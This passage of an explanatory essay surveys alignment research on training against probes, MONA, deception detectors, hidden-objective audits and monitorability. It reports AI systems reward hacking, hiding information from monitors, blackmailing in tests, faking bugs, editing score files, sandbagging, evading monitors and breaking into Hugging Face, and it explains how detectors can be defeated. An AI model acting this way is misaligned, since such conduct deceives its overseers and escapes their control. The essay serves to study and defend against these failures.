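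They used the probes in two ways. For preference training, the model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 comments, and a probe chose the most and least toxic. Training then made the less toxic reply more likely relative to the other. For supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to predict toxic comments from the internet while a probe supplied a penalty:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × (the probe's estimate of the probability of toxicity).

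λ sets the strength of the penalty. The aim was for the model to learn from unfiltered text without becoming more toxic. Before training, 22–23% of its replies were toxic.

| Training method | Toxic replies afterwards | AUROC of newly trained probes |
|---|---|---|
| Preference training with a text classifier | 11% | 77.0% |
| Preference training with one probe | 14% | 92.6% |
| Preference training with ten probes | 15% | 99.2% |
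| Supervised fine-tuning without a probe | 38% | 95.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning with one probe | 35% | 97.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning with ten probes | 35% | 95.7% |

Preference training with a probe reduced toxicity by more than a third, and the remaining toxicity was still easy to detect. Supervised fine-tuning with a probe barely limited the increase in toxicity, and the probe used in training became somewhat less accurate. Newly trained probes still detected toxicity, which suggests that developers could replace a probe when it becomes less accurate instead of maintaining a large set of them.

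These results come from one run of each method. The toxicity rates are based on 100 test prompts, so the difference between 38% and 35% is only three replies. Strengthening the penalty did not consistently help.

Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training encourages the model to keep the distinction between toxic and harmless replies. Another likely reason is that the probe chose the replies before training began, so changes in the model's activations never affected the probe's scores. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, the gradient passed directly through the probe. This difference doesn't explain why detection was worse after training with a text classifier, which also chose replies in advance.

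The training partly prevented toxic replies, but the model still represented toxicity internally. Wehner and Fritz couldn't tell whether the model had stopped producing toxic reasoning or only toxic text. The surviving representation is useful for monitoring, but a developer who wanted to eliminate the internal process would have no evidence of success.

### Removing or adding a concept during training

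Other methods change the activations during training instead of scoring them. Researchers have mainly tested these methods against emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on bad data from a narrow domain, such as insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

*Concept ablation* removes an unwanted concept from the activations throughout fine-tuning. If a direction v of length 1 represents the concept, the method replaces each activation vector h with

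h − (h · v)v.

The result has no component along v. Changing that component can't affect the loss, so gradient descent doesn't push the model to change it. The model has to fit the data in some other way, preferably by learning only the narrow task.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) removed a small group of directions linked to a misaligned persona. Afterwards, 0.0% of answers were broadly misaligned, compared with 27.5% when the same procedure removed random directions. The rate was almost the same when nothing was removed, and misaligned answers then appeared in 58 of 83 groups of questions, compared with none after the persona directions were removed.

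The random control removed the same number of directions from the same layers. However, the model may normally use the random directions less than the persona directions, and the experiment had no control matched for use. Part of the effect could therefore come from removing important directions, though a general loss of ability would not obviously make answers so well aligned. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) also found a reduction at two other model sizes with a different fine-tuning method.

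*BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalises changes in selected internal features instead of removing the features. Some of them become stronger as misalignment develops, and others become weaker. Constraining both groups worked better than constraining either alone. The best of several versions constrained 42 features and reduced emergent misalignment by 95%, while performance on the narrow task improved by about a quarter. Constraining more features usually made the model worse at the narrow task.

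Preventative steering seems to do the opposite, adding the unwanted trait during training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes how this works with persona vectors, each of which is the average difference between a model's activations when it shows a trait, such as sycophancy, and when it doesn't. Developers can subtract the vector from a finished model's activations to suppress the trait, or add it during fine-tuning so that the weights don't need to change to produce the trait.

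For example, suppose the model's activation along the sycophancy direction starts at 1, and fitting the training data requires 5. Ordinary training changes the weights until the activation reaches 5. If the developers add 4 during training, the activation is already at 5, so the weights can stay the same. When the developers stop adding 4, the activation returns to 1. In practice the result is unlikely to be this exact, because the vector is only an average and the data may affect related traits.

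All of these methods target behaviour, because they succeed if the model gives good answers after fine-tuning, even if it can still represent the bad persona.

### Rewarding one step at a time

Developers may also be able to prevent misconduct without detecting it, by changing what the reward encourages. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a method against reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the developers would not want. The paper focuses on hacks that need several steps, such as disabling a sensor and then exploiting its absence.

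In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose actions that increase its current reward plus its expected future rewards. This encourages it to prepare for a hack even if the preparation earns nothing by itself. MONA, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, counts only the current step. It chooses the action a in state s that maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a).

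Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only in ways that the overseer expects to be useful. The overseer may be a person, another model or a set of rules, but must not base its estimate on what happened after the action.

In one environment, an agent first writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code that has to pass them. The reward for the tests depends on whether they are correct, but not on whether they are thorough, so ordinary training encourages the agent to write trivial tests that its code will easily pass.

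Suppose correct tests earn 1 point, and the code later earns 0.6 on average with thorough tests but 1 with trivial ones. The totals are 1.6 and 2, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours trivial tests. MONA ignores the later reward when it trains the agent to write tests. If the overseer gives thorough tests 0.5 for future usefulness and trivial tests 0.2, the totals are 1.5 and 1.2, so MONA favours thorough tests. If the overseer can't tell them apart, both get the same score, so MONA still doesn't favour trivial tests.

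Farquhar and colleagues trained agents based on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, with ten random starts for each method. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning got a high measured reward by writing tests that were trivial to pass, but their code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA agents got a lower measured reward but wrote much better code.

The method also prevented the hacks that ordinary training produced in two other environments:

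- In a loan task, the applicant's nationality helps to predict whether a loan will do well, but the agent isn't supposed to use it. The agent rewrites each application under the eye of a monitor and then decides whether to approve it. Ordinary training taught the agent to pass the nationality to its later decision without alerting the monitor.
- In a simple grid world, the agent should move one block into a box while a camera watches. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera so that it could score with two blocks.

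Farquhar and colleagues did not need a detector for any of these hacks, and they gave the MONA agents no information that the ordinary agents lacked. They found that approval based on better foresight produced better agents, though even noisy approval could work well. When approval depended on actual outcomes, the hacks could return.

They prove the related result that a MONA agent, when choosing an action, has an incentive to influence the current state, its immediate reward and its approval, but not later states or rewards. An ordinary agent has an incentive to influence all of them. Sahbane and colleagues used the same general idea in their war game.

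Hubinger's argument about deceptive alignment requires the trained network to be myopic, but the theorem doesn't show this because it concerns the training objective. Farquhar and colleagues concede that a model may pursue a hack because of a character it acquired elsewhere. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action, so MONA can't prevent flattery or other deception that is rewarded within a single step.

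Another objection to MONA is that myopia reduces performance, since an agent won't learn excellent strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to giving up AlphaGo's "move 37", which looked like a mistake to expert Go players at first. They didn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose potential for harm they considered limited. It may become more worthwhile for agents whose plans people can't evaluate.

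### The dispute over using internals in training

MONA does not affect the tools used to read a network's internals, but methods that train on those internals may. In 2026, researchers disagreed publicly about whether to develop such methods.

Eliezer Yudkowsky had already raised this objection in 2022, arguing that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts selects partly for more aligned thoughts and partly for unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) calls training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". He argues that developers should train only on final outputs and keep the tools as an independent check.

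A made-up example shows the value of an independent check. Suppose one in five training runs produces an honest model, and a detector passes 95% of honest models but only 5% of dishonest ones. Out of 100 models, 19 honest and 4 dishonest ones pass, so a passing model has an 83% chance of being honest. If training against the detector taught every dishonest model to pass without making more models honest, that chance would fall to about 19%. Training against the detector might also make more models honest, and the disagreement is largely about how these effects compare.

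*Intentionally designing the future of AI*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, sets out a programme for using interpretability tools in training. Goodfire wants to break down what a model would learn from each example and let developers choose what to keep. For example, training on a maths solution written in pirate speech teaches the model both maths and pirate speech, but developers might want only the maths.

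Goodfire argues that deleting the pirate part of each update will eventually fail, because training on the data still reinforces pirate speech and the model learns another way to produce it. It therefore looks for interventions that don't work against what the data trains the model to do, a principle it calls "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation is the method for calculating gradients).

Goodfire's main evidence comes from reducing hallucinations, or made-up claims. The company used a probe to set the reward, but ran it on a frozen copy of the original model. Goodfire reports that hallucinations fell, that the method kept working over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model.

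This result is encouraging, but the setup is a special case. The frozen copy's activations depend only on the text it reads, so the trained model can affect its reward only through its outputs. In effect, the probe scores those outputs using another model's activations. The result is therefore weaker evidence about methods that score a model's own activations during training.

Goodfire suggests using interpretability tools that take little compute in training and ones that take more for testing, so that the tests remain an independent check. It acknowledges that this solution is hypothetical and that tools based on the same assumptions might all fail together.

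In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defends this research without committing himself to using the techniques in frontier models. He argues that some goals may be easier to specify through internals, such as ensuring that a model doesn't behave well only because someone is watching. Because all training, including training on outputs, puts pressure on an imperfect measure of good behaviour, he thinks researchers should test which measures withstand that pressure.

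Nanda expects these methods to work best when training can succeed in more than one way. If a model can fit insecure code either by learning a narrow habit or by becoming broadly malicious, an intervention only has to make the narrow habit easier to learn. He says concept ablation seems to work somewhat for this reason. An intervention has to be much more robust if the model can do well only by defeating it. Nanda is more worried about repeatedly retraining the probe as the model trains, since this could make the trait hard for any probe to detect.

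One commenter objects that developers who train on outputs can still check the model's written reasoning, and then its internals. If they also train on the internals and the signs of misconduct disappear, they may have nothing left to check. The commenter also expects AI companies to use a helpful method until someone proves that it hides misconduct, when the companies should have to prove that it doesn't.

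Nanda replies that there are several ways to check a model's internals, so other tools could still work if one kind of probe failed. He also doubts that current tools are worth protecting so much, since he doesn't trust any existing lie detector. This second reply is weaker, because developers might later need a tool that has become reliable, and training could already have damaged the signals that tool would need. Nanda thinks companies won't use these methods soon because their training systems would be hard to change, though another commenter estimates that adding a probe would take a few days.

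Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, wrote *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*. He agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about straightforward training of language models, but thinks a system with separate parts for beliefs and desires could be different.

Byrnes gives human compassion as an example. People can feel bad when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward seems to respond to the content of beliefs. In his account, that reward changes what people want, while other processes shape what they believe, so the reward doesn't directly train the beliefs to become unreadable.

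Byrnes later added the correction that if the system happened to form a deceptive plan that the detector missed, the reward could still reinforce that plan. He thinks the design is less obviously doomed than training a language model against a probe, but he doesn't claim that it would work.

A commenter suggests that developers could limit the updates to parameters responsible for desires, much as selective gradient masking limits where a model stores hazardous knowledge. However, nobody knows whether a language model has separate parameters for desires, or whether developers could create them without making the model less competitive.

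The objection is strongest when developers have only one good detector and train directly against it. It is weaker against preventative steering, which gives the model no detector score to improve. The experiments on internals above don't settle whether the objection holds for deception, because they concern toxicity, hallucinations and the effects of bad training data.

### Automated researchers choose the methods

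In August 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study in which AI agents chose the training methods themselves. The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, trained small open models to reduce ten kinds of misconduct, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and following harmful requests. For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed methods, trained the model for about 30 minutes at a time and shared their results.

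Three to five benchmarks measured each kind of misconduct. The score on each benchmark was how far training had moved the model from its original result towards a perfect one, as a share of the whole gap. An improvement from 40% to 70% would score 0.5. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these scores, which penalises uneven progress: scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have a geometric mean of only 0.4.

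The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept one benchmark entirely hidden from them. Another system rejected methods that copied answers from a stronger model or used benchmark data. The evaluation also disqualified methods that significantly reduced performance on mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following.

Anthropic reports that the agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the misconduct. For deception, tested on a model with 2 billion parameters, the average across runs was 85%. Methods proposed by experienced human researchers closed 20% on average, though the best of them came much closer to the agents' best. The comparison favours the agents because they could try about 150 methods, while the humans couldn't revise theirs.

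The best methods improved results on the hidden benchmarks for all ten kinds of misconduct and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Models trained with these methods also did better than the original models in almost all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke misconduct.

The experiments targeted behaviour, and their benchmarks scored answers, answer probabilities or records of the model's actions. None measured whether an internal computation had disappeared. For deception, the targeted behaviour was stating something that the model "privately knows to be false", but this knowledge still had to be inferred from the model's responses.

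Most of the 1,601 methods also used signals from outputs, with 56% relying mainly on supervised fine-tuning and 28% on preference training. About a quarter used activation steering, which adds or removes a direction in the activations.

Steering seems to have helped against sycophancy. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning with unrestricted training data closed only 4.5% of the gap. Allowing the agents to use self-distillation, which trains a model to match the word probabilities of a copy of itself, raised this to 18.7%. With no restrictions, the best method closed 26.4% by steering the copy away from sycophancy and then training the model to match it. Acting on internals therefore helped produce a better example of the wanted behaviour, and the loss did not need to include a detector score. These figures come from single runs, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

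Agents trying to reduce ten kinds of misconduct at once in a 32-billion-parameter model could reduce all ten, though often by making the model refuse harmless requests. The highest score was 48, but the best method that passed the checks on refusals and other side effects scored only 22, so a developer who measured only misconduct would have chosen a much less helpful model.

In another experiment, agents based on the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best method, which used about 2,400 training examples, had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the comparison covers only the ten kinds of misconduct the agents were trying to reduce.

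Chen and colleagues confirmed 39 cases of cheating in the agents' own 1,601 attempts. The agents most often cheated by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a lucky score. Chen and colleagues used a monitor that read the agents' reasoning, and they warn that it might miss an agent that tried harder to avoid detection.

The study also leaves out misconduct that nobody has a good way to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that on tasks that lack good measures, automated researchers could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements on the ten measured kinds of misconduct survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

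## What audits of large language models have found

Auditors examine a finished model for an unsafe property, usually without knowing whether the model has it. Before they can trust a method, they need to see it work on models that they already know have or lack the property. This is fairly easy for hazardous knowledge, because a question about virology has a right answer, but much harder for deception.

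### Why deception is hard to label

A deception detector is a method for telling when a model is deceiving someone, even if its outputs look honest. It could be a probe on the model's activations or a set of follow-up questions. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers can't yet measure how well any detector works because they lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. The paper focuses on strategic deception, so the correct label depends on what the model believes and is trying to achieve, and a transcript may not show either.

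One difficulty is that much deceptive behaviour is not strategic. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape. A dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden, without any idea of what its owner believes. If the dog keeps whining when the owner is clearly sceptical, it is probably acting from habit. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, would act differently if she expected her opponent to see through it.

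A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably more like the dog. Smith and colleagues raise the same doubt about the sleeper agents and about the loan agent in the MONA experiments. The loan agent described some applicants more critically, which conveyed their nationality without its monitor detecting it. It may have planned this concealment, or it may simply have acquired a habit of writing that way. Smith and colleagues guess that it was a habit, because the task was so narrow, but they say that only further investigation could settle the question.

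Role-play also makes tests of honesty harder to interpret. In one example from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model plays a guard at a secret facility and the President asks whether the documents there are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, falsely assured him that they were, which MASK counts as dishonest. But the reply also described the guard snapping to attention, as a novel would. The model may have been writing fiction, in which case the false line was no more deceptive than an actor's. When the team showed Gemini prompts from MASK and asked who had probably written them, it often named an AI safety researcher. It rarely did so for prompts from real users. This evidence is only suggestive, because the question itself may have made the model more likely to identify a prompt as a test.

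A model may also give a false answer without intending to deceive. In another test, the user asks for a single-letter answer to a biology question and says that the correct answer will help to build a weapon. Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model, frequently gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. Since this explanation would defeat any deception, the wrong letter may have been a way to refuse while keeping to the requested format. It may also have been an attempt to deceive that the model failed to conceal.

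A prompt can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini said it was Qwen, and kept saying so after they told it to stop role-playing. When the instructions said "Pretend you are Qwen", the same request made it identify as Gemini again. In the first case, the model may have believed it was Qwen. If so, a researcher who labelled its answer a lie, because Gemini gives its correct name in other conversations, would be training a lie detector on an honest mistake.

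Labels can miss lies as well. In one MASK example, an assistant at a church admits the staff know about rodents but invents a pest-control company and claims the animals stay away from the sanctuary. MASK checks only whether the assistant denied that the staff knew, so it counts the answer as honest.

Smith and colleagues, much like Ward and colleagues, hold that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it helps predict what it does. This works for animals because their goals are fairly obvious. If a hungry dog ignores a covered bowl, it probably doesn't know there is food inside. With a language model, researchers are unsure about both the goals and the beliefs. A chatbot also takes no actions apart from its words. Someone who says a safe is empty and comes back at night to open it shows that he didn't believe what he said, but a chatbot can only contradict itself,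 and it may be unclear which statement it believes.

### Ways around the labelling problem

Smith and colleagues consider several workarounds and find that none solves the problem by itself.

Researchers could look for any statement the model believes to be false, whatever its purpose. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception, but researchers would still have to establish what the model believes and decide whether lines in a role-play count. Such a detector could also miss a model that misleads people using only true statements, as a seller might by listing a car's good points and not mentioning that it had been in a crash.

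Researchers could label an answer deceptive if the model's written reasoning contains a plan to deceive. These labels are usually clear, but every example labelled deceptive would then contain words about deceiving, and a detector could do well just by spotting those words. Deception that the model didn't write about would be labelled honest, so researchers couldn't tell whether the detector worked on it.

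A third possibility is to train a model on documents that give it a known belief, and then train it to lie about that belief. Researchers must still check that the model holds the belief, and training the model to hide it makes this harder. The check is easier if the belief affects other behaviour. For example, a model that believes the user is a woman may give different advice, even if it doesn't explain why.

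Studying agents as they carry out tasks avoids some of these problems, because their actions can contradict their words. But suspicious behaviour in real tasks can have many innocent explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in them at all. A detector trained on simple lies might also work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but they point out that nobody could confirm it without examples of strategic deception.

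Their most promising proposal may be to test lie detectors in games where players benefit from lying. Two equally good players should each win half the time. If one of them gets a lie detector and starts to win more often, the detector is useful, and no one has had to label any statements. But in Werewolf, where a few players are secretly werewolves, a detector could help by recognising who has that role without recognising any lies.

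The labelling problem is a strong objection to any claim that a deception detector is, say, 99% accurate. It matters less if auditors only use the detector to choose which transcripts to read. They would need better evidence before stopping a release because of the detector's results.

### Whether deception leaves a common trace

Good labels would not be enough if cases of deception had nothing in common inside the model. Most models that deceive strategically today first write out their plans, which a monitor can look for. A probe might instead find a feature that is active whenever the model outputs a statement it represents as false.

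A language model that deceives may have no general feature for deception. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often makes discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside so that another can attack. An opponent can learn to expect these attacks, yet the program may have no component for them, because it finds each one through the same general search as its other moves. Smith and colleagues don't think language models work in quite this way, but the example makes Soares's argument about deep deceptiveness more concrete. If a model arrives at deceptive plans the way the program arrives at discovered attacks, the pattern will be visible in its behaviour, but a probe may have no general feature to detect.

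### The search for a planted objective

Auditors can practise on a model with a hidden objective that someone else already knows. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), describes such an exercise. Developers often train language models using a reward model, a second network that scores answers. Marks and colleagues trained a language model to treat reward models as having certain biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They also trained it to satisfy these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

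Four teams then examined the model without knowing what they were looking for. Three had its weights and training data, and all three discovered the objective. Between them, they studied features in the model's activations, tried prompts that might expose the objective, and searched the training data. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find the objective.

The exercise shows that auditors can uncover a hidden objective without being told what it is. It is weaker evidence about which kind of access matters, because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, and only one team had neither. The training data was also unusually helpful because it included documents written to teach the model about the biases. There might be no such documents for an objective that arose by accident in ordinary training. The teams also identified the model's objective, which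 is different from working out the computation the model used to pursue it.

A larger test suggests that access to internals doesn't guarantee an advantage. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) planted hidden behaviours in 56 language models and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated the models with different sets of tools. Tools for reading internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that need only the model's outputs, especially ones that use other models to write varied prompts. Some tools that worked well by themselves were little help to the agent, so a better investigator might learn more from the internals.

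Models were also much easier to audit when the researchers had planted the behaviour with synthetic documents rather than demonstrations. Marks and colleagues relied partly on documents, so their model may have been one of the easier ones to audit.

### Conduct and written reasoning in the models of 2026

When developers audit a model for release, nobody has a list of its secrets to check the results against. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's conduct is better than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from the company's own use of its coding agent, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. OpenAI also found it better at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope.

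At the same time, Astra's written reasoning became a worse guide to what it was doing. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's system card, which describes the decrease in monitorability as "substantial". OpenAI found that Astra can control its reasoning text better than Sol can and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past the company's internal monitors.

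OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides its reasoning in innocent-looking text, and therefore suggests that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It notes that most of the evidence comes from tests in which the model was told to evade its monitors. Such tests show what Astra can do when asked, but not how often it would do so unprompted.

If a monitor relies on the model's reasoning, the loss of readable reasoning makes the improvement in conduct harder to interpret. Suppose, using invented percentages, that the monitor catches 80% of Sol's serious misconduct and raises 100 flags, so Sol had 125 cases. Astra gets 50 flags, which means about 63 cases if the monitor still catches 80%, but 125 if it catches only 40%. Forkast, a news site, reports that monitors given only a model's actions do better on Astra than on Sol, which counts somewhat against the possibility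 that Astra misbehaves as often but is caught less. It also reports that Apollo Research found signs that Astra recognised a test in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort. As in the anti-scheming study, good conduct in tests may not carry over fully to real use.

OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning. Its findings about Astra's reasoning concern what the model writes and how much a monitor can infer from it, and none of them identifies a computation.

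Investigators face a similar limit when they try to explain misconduct after it has happened. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, which evaluates AI systems, studied the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It judged that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. An agent with either motive might break into the same system, so investigators could not identify the motive from the intrusion alone. They also have to examine what the agents wrote and did around that time, and their conclusions are less secure if the agents' writing leaves out part of their reasoning.

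Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, concludes that the model has "no new concerning alignment properties". It also says that Anthropic had assessed Claude Fable 5, a model at least as capable overall, as posing very low alignment risk. The conclusion covers only new properties, so Opus 5 could still have a problem that earlier models shared and that nobody had noticed in them. The conclusion also does not specify any computation that the model lacks.

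### Reading the words a model might say

Anthropic's interpretability researchers have examined the internals of some of the company's released models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they read concepts from a model's activations with a method they call the Jacobian lens.

At each word, a transformer passes a list of numbers from layer to layer. Each layer changes the list, and the last version determines which word comes next. The researchers measured how a small change in the list at a middle layer would affect the last layer, both at that word and at later ones. They averaged the result over 1,000 texts to get one matrix for each layer:

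J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all positions t′ ≥ t.

Here h_ℓ,t is the list of activations at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the list at the last layer and position t′. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ estimates its usual effect on the last layer. The model's output step then turns this estimate into a score for every word in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those the activation tends to make the model output, whether or not it does so this time.

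The researchers applied the lens to several cases from Anthropic's safety tests:

| Situation | What the model did | Some of the highest-scoring words |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down | It had not yet replied | leverage, scandal, threat, survival |
| Opus 4.5 receives made-up search results about Anthropic | It left the results out of its answer | fake, injection, fraud |
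| Opus 4.6 can't find a bug it was asked to look for | It decided to insert one and present it as a discovery | panic, fake |
| Opus 4.6 has to improve a system's performance score | It edited the score file | manipulation, realistic |

In the first case, words such as "fake" and "fictional" also scored highly, which suggests that Sonnet recognised the situation as a test. The researchers removed the directions for these and similar words from the model's activations and ran the scenario 180 times. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%. The model never attempted blackmail without the change, but did so in 13 runs (7%) with it.

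The represented concept therefore affected the model's behaviour, which probe accuracy alone could not have shown. The model still refused to blackmail in most of the altered runs, often on the grounds that it was wrong, so its refusals didn't depend entirely on recognising the test.

The team also examined the model from Marks and colleagues' exercise. "Reward" and "bias" were often among its 25 highest-scoring words, even on prompts like "What is 17 times 23?" In a similar model without the planted objective, neither word appeared in the top 25. This is a striking result for a method that needs so few resources, but the researchers already knew the objective and chose which words to count, while the teams in 2025 had to find it without that help.

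### Changing the concepts by training

The same study tested whether developers can change these concepts through training. The researchers interrupted partly finished tasks with a question, such as what the most honest next step would be, and trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer with a reflection on its principles. They trained it only on the reflections, then tested it on uninterrupted tasks.

On a test in which an agent has already faked a software bug and must report on its work, the average dishonesty score was 0.25 for the original model and 0.07 for the trained model, where 1 is the worst. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" scored higher in the trained model before it wrote anything. When the researchers removed the directions for 176 such words, the trained model's score rose to 0.22, while the original model's stayed at 0.25. These new concepts therefore seem to account for most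 of the improvement.

On a second test, in which the model's instructions contain a hidden order to deceive the user, the score improved from 0.38 to 0.05. Removing the ethical words raised it only to 0.23, and also worsened the original model's score, to 0.48. Part of the improvement must therefore have another source, which the researchers did not identify.

The training signal here came entirely from outputs, not from the lens's scores, so the method may be less likely than training against a detector to teach a model to hide its concepts from the lens. However, the experiment aimed to add concepts connected with honesty, and it doesn't show that the model lost any ability to plan a deception.

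### From a concept to a computation

Finding a concept in a model doesn't show how the model uses it. Sonnet may have refused to blackmail because it expected someone to be watching. It may have treated the emails as a story in which it was supposed to play the ethical assistant. Or it may have learned that prompts of this kind call for a refusal. In all three cases, the concept "fictional" would be active, and removing it could lead to more blackmail. But the first would be much more worrying, because the model would be behaving well only to avoid getting caught.

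A training experiment in the same study shows more clearly that a concept can appear without the behaviour it might be expected to explain. Researchers first trained a model on documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then rewarded it for its results on such tasks, and it learned to cheat. The lens detected words like "fake", "secretly" and "trick" when the final model began to answer ordinary coding requests. Many of these words were already present after training on the documents, before the model learned to cheat. They became more prominent as it learned, so they are useful as a warning, but their presence can't show that the computation responsible for cheating already exists.

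The lens also produces an unordered list of words. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" may all score highly without showing how the model connects them. "Threat", "leverage" and "solution" are consistent with a model choosing blackmail as the solution to a threat, but also with a model noticing that somebody might choose it. To show that the model searches, auditors would have to trace how it forms plans and selects among them, as Taufeeque and colleagues largely did for the Sokoban agent. None of the 2026 audits described here did this for a released language model.

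In their survey of this field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly caution researchers about what they can conclude from the presence of information in a network. They consider it unclear whether current methods for studying internal mechanisms are good enough to deal with the failures that behavioural tests miss.

Failing to find a concept is even weaker evidence. The lens has one direction for each item in the model's vocabulary, so it may miss ideas with no one-word name. Its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. In the layers where it works, about 25 words are active at a time, and together they explain less than 10% of the variation in the activations beyond what random directions would explain.

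Some of the model's computation also bypasses these words. When the researchers removed the ten strongest word directions across many layers, the model could hardly answer questions requiring two steps of reasoning, but it could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. The model can also learn from the lines above when to start a new line, even though no word for the line's length appears in the lens. The researchers warn that misconduct could become automatic in the same way if training reinforced it often enough, and they don't claim that monitoring these words is sufficient.

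No published audit appears to have certified that a large language model lacks a particular mechanism. To certify that a model never runs a search for deceptive plans, an auditor would have to account for the activations that the lens doesn't explain and for inputs that nobody has tried.
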